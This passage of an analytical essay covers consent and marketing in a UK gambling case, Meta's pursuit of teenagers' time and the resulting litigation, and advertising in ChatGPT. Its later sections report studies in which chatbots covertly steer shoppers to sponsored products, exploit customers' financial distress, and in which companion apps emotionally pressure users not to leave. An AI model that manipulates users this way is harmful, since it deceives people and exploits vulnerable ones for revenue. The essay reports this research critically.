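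The Court of Appeal overturned her decision on 21 April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. Lord Justice Warby held that the test is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that the request was clear and left a real choice. It does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and it is "neither necessary nor relevant" to ask whether that particular customer was vulnerable.

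Warby relied partly on the wording of the law, which defines consent as an "indication" of someone's wishes. He also argued that the High Court's test was unworkable because a company could never rule out a hidden addiction, however good its forms were. The same problem would arise for sellers of alcohol, or when a third party was blackmailing a customer. The court also found the trial unfair to Sky Betting. RTM had argued that he didn't consent, not that addiction made his consent invalid, so the company had too little chance to answer the point that decided the case.

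Warby's practical argument is persuasive for a business that knows little about its customers, but less obviously so for one with 500 data points on each of them. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner had proposed an exception that would make a customer's vulnerability relevant if the company knew, or ought to have known, about it. RTM's lawyers did not adopt the idea. The court rejected it, mainly because judges would have to investigate the state of mind of both the customer and the company.

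### What fell with the High Court ruling

Collins Rice had also held that Sky Betting unlawfully used cookies to personalise its direct marketing to RTM. The Court of Appeal overturned this because there was no evidence that information from cookies went into the emails, phone calls and special offers he complained about. Sky Betting gave evidence that it used cookie data for adverts on social media and other websites, and built its customer profiles mainly from transactions. The company accepted that its method of getting consent for cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate.

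Her finding that the profiling was unlawful was overturned too, because it depended on her conclusions about consent and cookies. She had called the profiling "parasitic" on the collection of data and the delivery of marketing, meaning that the profiling had no separate purpose that could make it lawful. Several news outlets, including Computer Weekly and Bailiwick Express, presented the word as describing how the company treated its customer.

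None of Sky Betting's five grounds of appeal concerned the high-value rating or the triggers that RTM could never reach. The rating and the triggers remain the best public evidence of how the company's systems treated him. But the Court of Appeal set the whole decision aside, so another judge may look at the evidence again.

### Whether the marketing caused the losses

RTM says the marketing made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. No court has decided whether that is true, because Collins Rice left compensation for a later hearing. Sky Betting can fairly point out that a man with a compulsion might have lost the money without any emails, and that heavy gambling leads to heavy marketing as well as resulting from it.

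He activated his account in April 2017 and received no direct marketing until 28 July, so comparing his losses before and after that date would be a limited test of the marketing's effect. A rise would suggest that the marketing contributed, but people whose gambling is getting worse may also be more likely to opt in to offers.

Experiments would provide better evidence. If Sky Betting withheld some campaigns from randomly chosen customers, it could measure how much the emails increased losses among people who gambled as heavily as RTM. The result would be an average for the group, so it could not prove what happened to him, but it might show whether his claim is more likely than not.

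### The hearings to come

After further argument, the Court of Appeal itself decided that RTM's consent to direct marketing was valid, according to Lopez. It sent the remaining claims, including one that Sky Betting used his data unfairly, to a different High Court judge.

Warby suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that a condition had compromised the person's ability to choose. RTM had not put his case that way, so the new judge may not consider it. At the original trial, Sky Betting's barrister accepted that a gambling company could not rely on its "legitimate interests", an alternative to consent, to justify marketing to a problem gambler if it had "grounds to know" about the problem. Collins Rice made no finding on whether Sky Betting had such grounds.

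If only actual knowledge counted, a company could reduce its legal risk by building a weak harm model or setting its triggers too high to reach. A "should have known" test would let a court ask why a company that could predict which customers would bet during a match had failed to notice that one of them was in trouble.

The law on consent could also change again. On 28 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of a further appeal, according to its case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The summary lists three issues, without specifying which the court will hear: whether consent has a subjective element, when the Court of Appeal may decide a point without hearing from both sides, and when it may send a case to a different judge.

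## How did goals for time spent shape products used by teenagers?

Sky Betting had a record of how much money its customers lost. Instagram and YouTube are free for most users, and advertisers pay for those users' attention. A 14-year-old who scrolls until one in the morning loses sleep rather than money, and neither company records that loss in its accounts.

A rough formula connects her time to the company's income:

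advertising revenue = users × hours per user × adverts per hour × revenue per advert

If nothing else changes, 12% more hours of use brings in 12% more revenue. The real gain would probably be smaller, because advertisers don't raise their budgets just because people scroll for longer, so each advert would sell for less. But product designers have much more influence over hours of use than over advertisers' budgets.

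### Why Meta wanted younger users

In 2026, lawyers in Los Angeles and Oakland showed juries years of Meta's internal messages. In a 2015 email, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that his goal for 2016 was to increase the time users spent by 12%, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial* describes this goal as being for teenagers in particular. A 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* that employees also wrote that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017.

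Zuckerberg testified that teenagers account for less than 1% of Meta's revenue, which would have been about $2 billion at most in 2025. Their value to the company comes from how long they keep using its products. According to Luciano-Adams, an internal presentation from 2018 showed that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of people who joined at 20. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes the presentation's recommendation, which a lawyer read out in court: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

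This is the logic of customer lifetime value. Suppose, using invented figures, that an adult user brings in $100 a year, and that 40% of people who join at 11 are still users as adults, compared with 10% of people who join at 20. Each 11-year-old is then worth an expected $40 a year in adulthood and each 20-year-old $10, even if the child brings in nothing at first. But the retention figure doesn't prove that recruiting more children would work this well, because children who got round Facebook's minimum age of 13 were presumably already keener than average.

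Teenagers may also bring in their families as users. In a January 2021 memo quoted by Shepparton News, a Meta researcher argued that the company needed to recognise "a teen's influence within the household" to gain and keep users.

Meta's lawyers said that employees' remarks about "going after" under-13s referred to possible products for that age group, which the company has since abandoned. That may explain some of the messages, but it fits less well with documents that set goals for the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram itself. Zuckerberg said he couldn't remember the context of those documents.

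### Whether time was still a goal

Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that he did not give Instagram's teams goals to increase the time people spend. In Los Angeles, he said that Meta had dropped such goals long ago and that people use a product more when it is valuable to them. Luciano-Adams reports that most of the documents about time spent do date from 2017 or 2018.

In a 2022 performance review, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described his primary goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". Executives also tracked "milestones" for average daily use, which went from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to a short news summary, Particle's *Court Docs Show Instagram Tracked Rising Use, Prioritized Teens*.

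Zuckerberg defended measuring time spent as one of the few ways to compare Meta with its competitors. A company can measure time spent without trying to maximise it. But if designers have to justify changes that make people leave earlier and don't have to justify changes that make them stay longer, then time spent is an objective, whatever the company calls it.

### How a feature adds minutes

Unlike a magazine, an infinite feed has no last page, so the reader never reaches a natural place to stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer decides to stop. Notifications bring back people who have left, and like counts give someone who has just posted a reason to keep checking. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a young woman known as Kaley, testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to see how many likes she had, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google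 to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

Adults give in to these features too. A 12-year-old has less practice at stopping, and often nobody else awake to tell her to.

Meta's staff could see some of the results. Attorney General Lynn Fitch's *Meta suit summary* (2024), which sets out Mississippi's case, quotes a data scientist who wrote that the only insight in the charts from a 2021 analysis was that teenagers were "really into using IG at 11 pm", when they should probably have been asleep. A senior researcher wrote "IG is a drug", according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms*. Meta's lawyer answered that employees use loose language in private and that jurors would hear what the researcher later did to make Instagram safer, according to The Straits Times' *Meta rejects allegations it sought to hook children as landmark trial begins* (2026).

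In *Teen Mental Health Deep Dive*, an internal study from 2019, Instagram's researchers wrote that teenagers had "an addicts' narrative" about their use of the app. The teenagers wished they cared less about it but felt unable to help themselves.

Whether this counts as addiction is disputed. Mosseri testified that he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to social media, according to PBS's *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*. In 2018, Facebook's own researchers noted that no medical definition of Facebook addiction existed and proposed instead to study use that people "find difficult to control despite negative impacts", according to Egypt Independent.

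Outside economists have tried to estimate how much social media use comes from a lack of self-control. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song offered adults limits on their phone apps and payments for using them less, and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The figure for teenagers could be higher or lower. But if people would rather not have spent roughly a third of their time on these apps, a target for total time rewards a company for that third as much as for the rest.

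### The test that hid the likes

The documents mostly show goals in one place and features in another. The clearest view of how one affected the other comes from a feature that made the numbers worse. In November 2019, Facebook and Instagram announced Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts while letting users see their own. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper based on leaked documents and published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, gives the results for Instagram:

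| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Clicks on adverts | −0.92% | ±0.30 points |
| Adverts shown in the feed | −0.06% | ±0.19 points |

Users saw about as many adverts as before but clicked on fewer. Engagement also fell, both among teenagers and overall. But likes became less important to users, and people in the test noticed good effects on themselves and others.

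The research team tentatively recommended launching on Instagram but called this "a judgment call" because the findings did not strongly support a launch. The team was also impressed by how well policymakers, the press and academics had received the idea. The launch was due to begin on 3 March 2020 but didn't. A later internal document set out two options: launch with adjustments, or block the feature because it had failed to meet commercial targets, including revenue.

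Instagram released the option to hide like counts in May 2021, 14 months late and switched off by default. The company explained that some people had benefited from not seeing the counts and others had found it annoying. Participants in the tests did react in both ways, and one said he would scroll past a meme unless it had a lot of likes. The pandemic also began in the month of the planned launch and may account for some of the delay.

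Mixed reactions are a good reason to offer a choice, but they don't settle what the default should be. Most people leave settings alone. If, hypothetically, one teenager in ten ever changed such a setting, hiding likes by default would protect nine in ten, while offering it as an option would protect one in ten. Instagram chose the version that would cost it least. The documents show that it considered revenue, but not that revenue decided the matter.

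On Facebook, teenagers responded much as they had on Instagram, but older users had never worried much about likes. The researchers recommended dropping the project there. Teenagers were only about 5% of Facebook's users, so a benefit to them barely affected an assessment of whether "people" had a problem.

### Decisions that are harder to read

It is less clear whether goals for time spent shaped Meta's decision on beauty filters, which reshape a user's face in a photograph. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reports that several senior executives, including Mosseri, supported a 2019 proposal to disable some of the filters, and that Zuckerberg rejected it. Experts hired by Meta had linked the filters to body-image problems among girls. Zuckerberg testified that banning them would have been "paternalistic" and that Meta let people use the filters but did not recommend them. This may have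 been his real reason. The public accounts of the decision do not include a test of how a ban would have affected usage.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest how safety could lose out without anyone deciding against it. A witness before the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) quoted a Meta employee who wrote that "child safety is an explicit non-goal this half". In corporate planning, a non-goal is something a team has agreed not to work on for now. The quotation does not include the team's name. When Instagram staff were preparing a presentation for Mosseri on harmful content that teenagers see, Meta's lawyers advised them to limit the data they showed him because of his "litigation exposure". Michigan Public (2026) reported that Mosseri was unaware of this advice but thought it made sense to check that the information was accurate.

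Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who testified for the states, thought the company could have done much more. He called it "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it". He said harm to teenagers stayed high because senior leaders had set a target for increasing time spent but not for reducing harm.

### Adverts aimed at a mood

When people spend time on an app, the company can also learn how they feel. In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook's Australian staff told a bank that the company could work out when young people, including 14-year-olds, felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". An advertiser with this information could reach teenagers at the kind of low moment that Calo described marketers looking for.

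Facebook denied that it offered any tool for targeting people by emotional state. It said that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and had never been used to guide adverts. It admitted that the research had not gone through the company's normal review.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and had shared this information with advertisers. For example, she said, if a girl deleted a selfie, an advertiser might take that as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta dismissed her testimony as false.

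Her account supports the leaked document but isn't fully independent of it, since she worked at Facebook when it leaked and both describe much the same practice. Neither includes records of adverts shown to teenagers because of their mood.

Facebook's denial also covers only the options it gives advertisers. Even if advertisers cannot choose to target people who feel worthless, the system that decides who sees each advert could still learn that people who have just deleted a photograph tend to click on adverts for make-up. Engineers could check this by comparing the adverts teenagers saw in the hour after deleting a selfie with those the same teenagers saw at that hour on other days.

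### The verdicts

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming Kaley, a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at six. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

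Meta's share of the $6 million is $4.2 million, an amount it took in from advertising roughly every nine minutes in the second quarter of 2026. But the case was a bellwether, a test case that lawyers use to judge what others are worth, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. At $4.2 million each, they would cost Meta $8.4 billion.

In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

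A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children, in a case about sexual predators. In August a judge there added $567 million to address teenagers' mental health. (New Mexico's later $25 billion privacy ruling is a separate matter.)

### What Meta agreed to change

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, according to the list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta's announcement (2026) also names Texas.

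Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years and up to $17.2 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year. If teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's revenue, that is more than half of its annual revenue from them.

The settlement treats the features very differently:

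| Feature | For users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Use beyond two hours a day, Facebook and Instagram combined | Blocked unless a parent allows it |
| Use between midnight and 6 a.m. | Blocked unless a parent allows it |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent allows them |
| Notifications at night and in school hours | Muted by default, with some exceptions |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Banned |
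| Autoplay | On, but the teenager or a parent can turn it off |
| Personalised feed | On, but the teenager or a parent can choose a chronological one |
| Infinite scroll | No change |

Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more don't count towards the two hours. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Bansal and Hendrix (2026) quote the Stanford researcher Jennifer King, who objected that the deal leaves infinite scroll in place.

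Under a daily cap of 120 minutes, Meta gains little from keeping a teenager scrolling past the limit, but it can still make the app as hard to leave as before until then. Average use is 46 minutes a day, so most users will probably never reach the limit. Those who do will be the heaviest users, who are also the most likely to have lost control of their use, so the cap targets the right people even if it changes little for everyone else. Hiding likes by default is close to a change that Instagram tested in 2019 and then released turned off by default.

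If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules, the limit falls to an hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta owes the remaining $5 billion of the settlement only if its competitors accept similar limits and comparable payments.

Because Meta settled, the judge never ruled on whether its goals had led it to break the law. Individuals and school districts can still sue. Meta settled on 30 October during jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap settled three days later, ending the trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

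### Did the apps cause the harm?

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's harm. That standard allows for other causes, so the jury did not have to find that social media caused her depression and anxiety. The judge also told jurors to ignore the content she had watched, because US law shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The verdict therefore concerns how the design of two products affected her.

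Meta and Google pointed to the abuse at home described in her medical records, and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube added that she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. That is a good argument against the claim that Shorts hooked her, though she had used YouTube for years before Shorts existed.

The argument about her home life is weaker than it looks, because a child who is unhappy at home has more reason to escape into her phone and may find it harder to put down. That makes her vulnerable in the sense used here. Her family may well explain why she was at risk, but a company can still have profited from that risk and made things worse. The defence would succeed if she would have been just as ill without the apps, but nobody can observe what would have happened to one person without them.

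Research on large groups has had mixed results on whether social media harms young people's mental health. Zuckerberg cited a National Academies report that had found no evidence of a causal link. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, which is otherwise critical of Meta, lists work from Oxford, Stanford, the University of California, Irvine and the UK's Medical Research Council that found little evidence of a link. But in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in its first years, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Their method gives better evidence of cause than a survey does, but they studied college students rather than 13-year-olds, and Facebook had no infinite feed in 2005.

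Meta's internal data are also mixed. According to a press report that a forum user, Maeve, reposted, staff acknowledged in one document that people who used Facebook more had lower well-being, but added that the effect reversed when staff followed people over time. In a survey that both sides used in Oakland, one in five teenagers felt worse after using Meta's apps, while 41% felt positive.

Both sides can be right about a survey like that. Suppose an app noticeably worsens the mood of 20% of teenagers, slightly improves that of 40% and doesn't affect the rest. If the harm to each teenager in the first group is twice as large as the benefit to each in the second, the average effect is zero, and a study of averages would find no link. A weak average link is therefore compatible with serious harm to a minority, but it isn't evidence of such harm. Getting that evidence would require following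 teenagers already at risk, such as those in Meta's study of eating-disorder content, and changing how the app works for them.

The settlement may accidentally create a rough experiment. Florida and New Mexico are missing from both lists of participating states, so by early 2027 a teenager in Georgia should face the two-hour limit and the night block, while one across the border in Florida may not. Researchers could compare how sleep and depression change in the two states, particularly among the heaviest users. The comparison would be imperfect because Florida has its own social media law for minors and teenagers can move to TikTok when they are locked out of Instagram. Meta has also agreed to share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation. Those users could differ from the ones who refuse, but their records would at least show who had been reaching two hours before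 the limit took effect.

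## What changes when the marketing runs through a chatbot?

Social media companies infer from clicks and pauses that a teenager is unhappy or that a tenant is short of money. Users often tell a chatbot such things directly. The tenant might type that he owes three months' rent, that his landlord has threatened to evict him and that he hasn't told his family. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, calling ChatGPT users' conversations "an archive of human candor that has no precedent".

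A chatbot can also adapt its pitch during the conversation by writing a new reply to each doubt the customer raises, whereas a website can show one of several prepared adverts. It can give advice and promote a product in the same voice. A shopper can scroll past a sponsored search result, but as Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the boundary between advert and answer disappears when the model that answers her question also selects which products to promote.

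All this makes exploitation easier, but so far there is much less evidence of it than of scam adverts on Facebook.

### Adverts in ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that internal documents later projected that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts and published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The principles include that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers do not see conversations, and that the company does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

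OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Labelled adverts appeared below the answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matched them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to adverts. The company showed no adverts to people it knew or predicted to be under 18, and none near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.

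By 31 August, ChatGPT's adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them and they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Other companies also use conversations to choose adverts. Google uses both the user's question and the generated answer to choose adverts for its AI search summaries, and Microsoft uses signals from conversations, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Since December 2025, Meta has used people's chats with its AI assistant to personalise adverts on its apps. Something a person tells the assistant can therefore affect what appears in their Instagram feed days later, when they are no longer thinking about the conversation.

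Anthropic, by contrast, used a Super Bowl commercial to declare that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of adverts, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Staying ad-free keeps advertisers' interests out of the conversation, but a company that relies on subscriptions still gains when customers keep coming back.

### How a separate advert could still exploit someone

OpenAI runs the system that selects adverts separately from the one that writes replies. But the advert system includes a language model that reads the chat and nominates adverts (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), the advert system interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction.

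Vulnerable users are still at risk when advertisers can't see their conversations. In the earlier auction example, the fraudulent scheme reached the tenant without its operators learning who he was. By August, most campaigns on ChatGPT either paid per click or used bidding optimised for an outcome, and many advertisers were reporting their conversions to OpenAI. A system trained on such reports could learn that people who mention unpaid rent respond well to certain offers. This is a prediction based on how such auctions work, and nobody has publicly documented it in ChatGPT.

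OpenAI also has a protection that a social media feed would struggle to match. It assesses whether each conversation is suitable for advertising, to keep adverts out of "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts", according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A model that can recognise distress can block an advert as easily as it can sell one. At ChatGPT's size, though, a good filter still misses many people. If 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users had a conversation in distress and the filter caught 95% of them, 600,000 people a week would get through. (Both percentages are invented, and some of those people would be on plans without adverts.)

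It is unclear how the filter would treat the tenant. OpenAI's examples of sensitive topics do not include debt, and *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company began to allow some adverts for health and financial products in August. The tenant is also more likely than the homeowner to see adverts at all, because people who are short of money are less likely to pay for a plan without adverts. Free users can opt out, but they then get fewer messages a day.

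### When the model does the selling

Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

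The last column shows the average share of each person's guesses about promoted books that were right. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot under instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
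| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot under instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance, so moving the shop into a chat changed little by itself. The larger change came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Labels barely helped, perhaps because they identified the sponsored books but didn't disclose that the chatbot's reasons were part of the advert.

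The models promoted sponsored books mostly through biased comparisons and rarely made plainly false claims. They linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes, and either attached far more caveats to the other books or described them in a bland sentence or two. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had disparaged the alternatives, but the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not explain all of that pattern.

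This is good evidence of what the models can do, but not evidence that any company tells them to do it. It also doesn't show exploitation, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were, on average, as good as the rest. Participants could also swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. That seems generous, since roughly two-thirds of people in every group preferred the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

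Steering can cost the customer more when the sponsored product is worse. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. In the repeat, which used 12 models, the sponsored recommendations largely stopped when the user briefly asked for a table. This is an easy defence for anyone who suspects they are being steered. But in the book experiment fewer than one in four people noticed the persuasion, and someone who is frightened or exhausted may be less likely to check.

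Neither experiment tested whether models treat susceptible customers differently. The closest evidence is still Jiang and colleagues' study, in which most models with a hidden sales goal used a customer's money trouble or distress to persuade them. The customers were invented, so the claim that such targeting would cost real people money is still a prediction.

The book experiment is most directly relevant to "Sponsored Agents", a product that OpenAI began testing in September. A person who clicks on an advert in ChatGPT can start a conversation with a business's sponsored agent, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A promise that adverts will not influence ChatGPT's own answers offers little protection in that conversation, because the business is paying for it. If the tenant clicked on a lender's advert, he could end up explaining his arrears to the lender's agent.

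### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. Most make money from subscriptions, extra features or adverts, all of which bring in more when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

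| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. Others were harsher: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

Flourish, a wellness app, sold no premium extras at the time, which fits the idea that the business model matters, but Flourish is only one app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters, so some of the clingy behavior may reflect the kind of character that users like. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companies instructed the chatbots to use these tactics or whether training produced them.

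In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study, then said goodbye. When it replied with a neutral farewell, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one, though by less. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, three-quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave.

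Some of this is ordinary politeness, because an unfinished remark invites a question in a way that "Goodbye and take care" does not. Losing a minute and a half also matters little to most people. But the hook worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it did not depend on a long attachment.

In a further experiment, people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral message and 74 after one in which the companion grabbed the user by the arm. After "one more thing", the message that had kept people longest, it was 43, no worse than neutral. A company that ran an A/B test tracking time spent and cancellations would probably choose that message, even if nobody there had thought of it as manipulation.

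The heaviest users may also encounter this tactic most often. In data from real conversations, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of chats overall, but in more than half of the longest ones. The audit shows that popular apps use the tactic, and the experiments show that it keeps ordinary adults chatting longer. Neither followed lonely people or teenagers over months, so serious harm to people who depend on the apps is predicted but not yet shown.

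### Whether advertising will change the answers

Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February, the day the company began testing adverts. She had spent two years helping to guide its safety policies and shape how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She does not object to adverts in themselves, since models are expensive to run, but she worries that a company that comes to depend on advertising will gradually change its product to suit, whatever it first promised. In *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, Hitzig writes that she most fears a technology that manipulates the people who use it for free, or one that benefits only those who can pay.

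OpenAI replies that it keeps adverts separate from answers and puts users' trust ahead of revenue, a position it published before she left and has repeated since.

Both could be right about the present, because separate software does not guarantee separate decisions. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT on the tenant's question about debt. The first names a free advice service in a single reply. The second asks three follow-up questions before it gives the same answer, so it sends four replies. If one reply in five carries an advert worth two cents, the first version earns 0.4 cents per conversation and the second 1.6 cents. The advert system has no influence on the wording of either. But if the company counts advertising revenue when it decides which version to launch, adverts will have shaped the advice. (The follow-up questions might also make the advice better, which would make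 the decision easy to defend.)

The financial pressure will probably grow. Axios reports that OpenAI projects $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. In August, it was earning roughly a dollar a year per weekly user. To meet the projection, it would need about $28 per user, even if it tripled its audience to 3.6 billion.

The advertising business has already changed a good deal:

| | February 2026 | By October 2026 |
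|---|---|---|
| Choice between advertisers | The most relevant to the chat comes first | An auction, with most campaigns bidding for clicks or outcomes |
| Format | Labelled advert below the answer | Also image adverts and Sponsored Agents, both in testing or about to be |
| OpenAI's promise about answers | Adverts do not influence them | The same |

Southern counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) adds that OpenAI can now alter advertisers' headlines to make adverts more relevant. OpenAI said in February that it would add formats, objectives and ways of buying, so none of this breaks a promise. But it shows how quickly a cautious test became a business that optimises for sales, as Hitzig feared. Hitzig also feared that the answers themselves would change, which remains a prediction. Such a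 system would not be hard to build, since *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) already proposes a way to put labelled adverts inside the reply.

### What would show who is right

OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the adverts. Those results could stay good even if the chatbot's answers began to favour advertisers. In the book experiment, people who used the chatbots were more satisfied than those who used the search page, and most of the people the models tried to persuade did not notice.

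Outsiders could run a more direct test by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts and counting how often the answers recommend a company that advertises. If the usual rate were 20%, about 1,100 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. A clear difference would refute OpenAI's claim. If there were no difference, Hitzig could still be right, because both groups might be using a model that advertising revenue had already shaped.

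Researchers could detect a slower change by asking every new version of ChatGPT a fixed set of questions about debt, loneliness and shopping. They would count how often it mentioned free options, suggested a purchase or prolonged the conversation. Asking Claude the same questions would help separate the effect of adverts from general trends in how companies build chatbots.

The best evidence is OpenAI's internal records of which numbers it uses to decide whether to launch a new model. Hitzig's case would be strong if those numbers included advertising revenue, or a proxy for it such as replies per conversation. OpenAI could strengthen its own case by pointing to a version that it rejected for giving worse answers, even though that version earned more from adverts.

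Exploitation needs its own test, because the adverts beneath a chatbot's answers could target people in trouble even if the answers stayed independent. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees adverts on the free and low-cost plans. Researchers could build on such work by running pairs of conversations that differ only in a sentence about unpaid rent and comparing the adverts that follow. They would then need to ask real users, some months after clicking on those adverts, whether they were better or worse off.

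## Do lost users and competition stop companies from exploiting people?

OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep adverts out of ChatGPT's answers, because people who stop trusting it can switch to another chatbot. The same applies to any company that depends on repeat customers. If exploited users leave, a company that wants to maximise long-term profit will protect its users without being told to.

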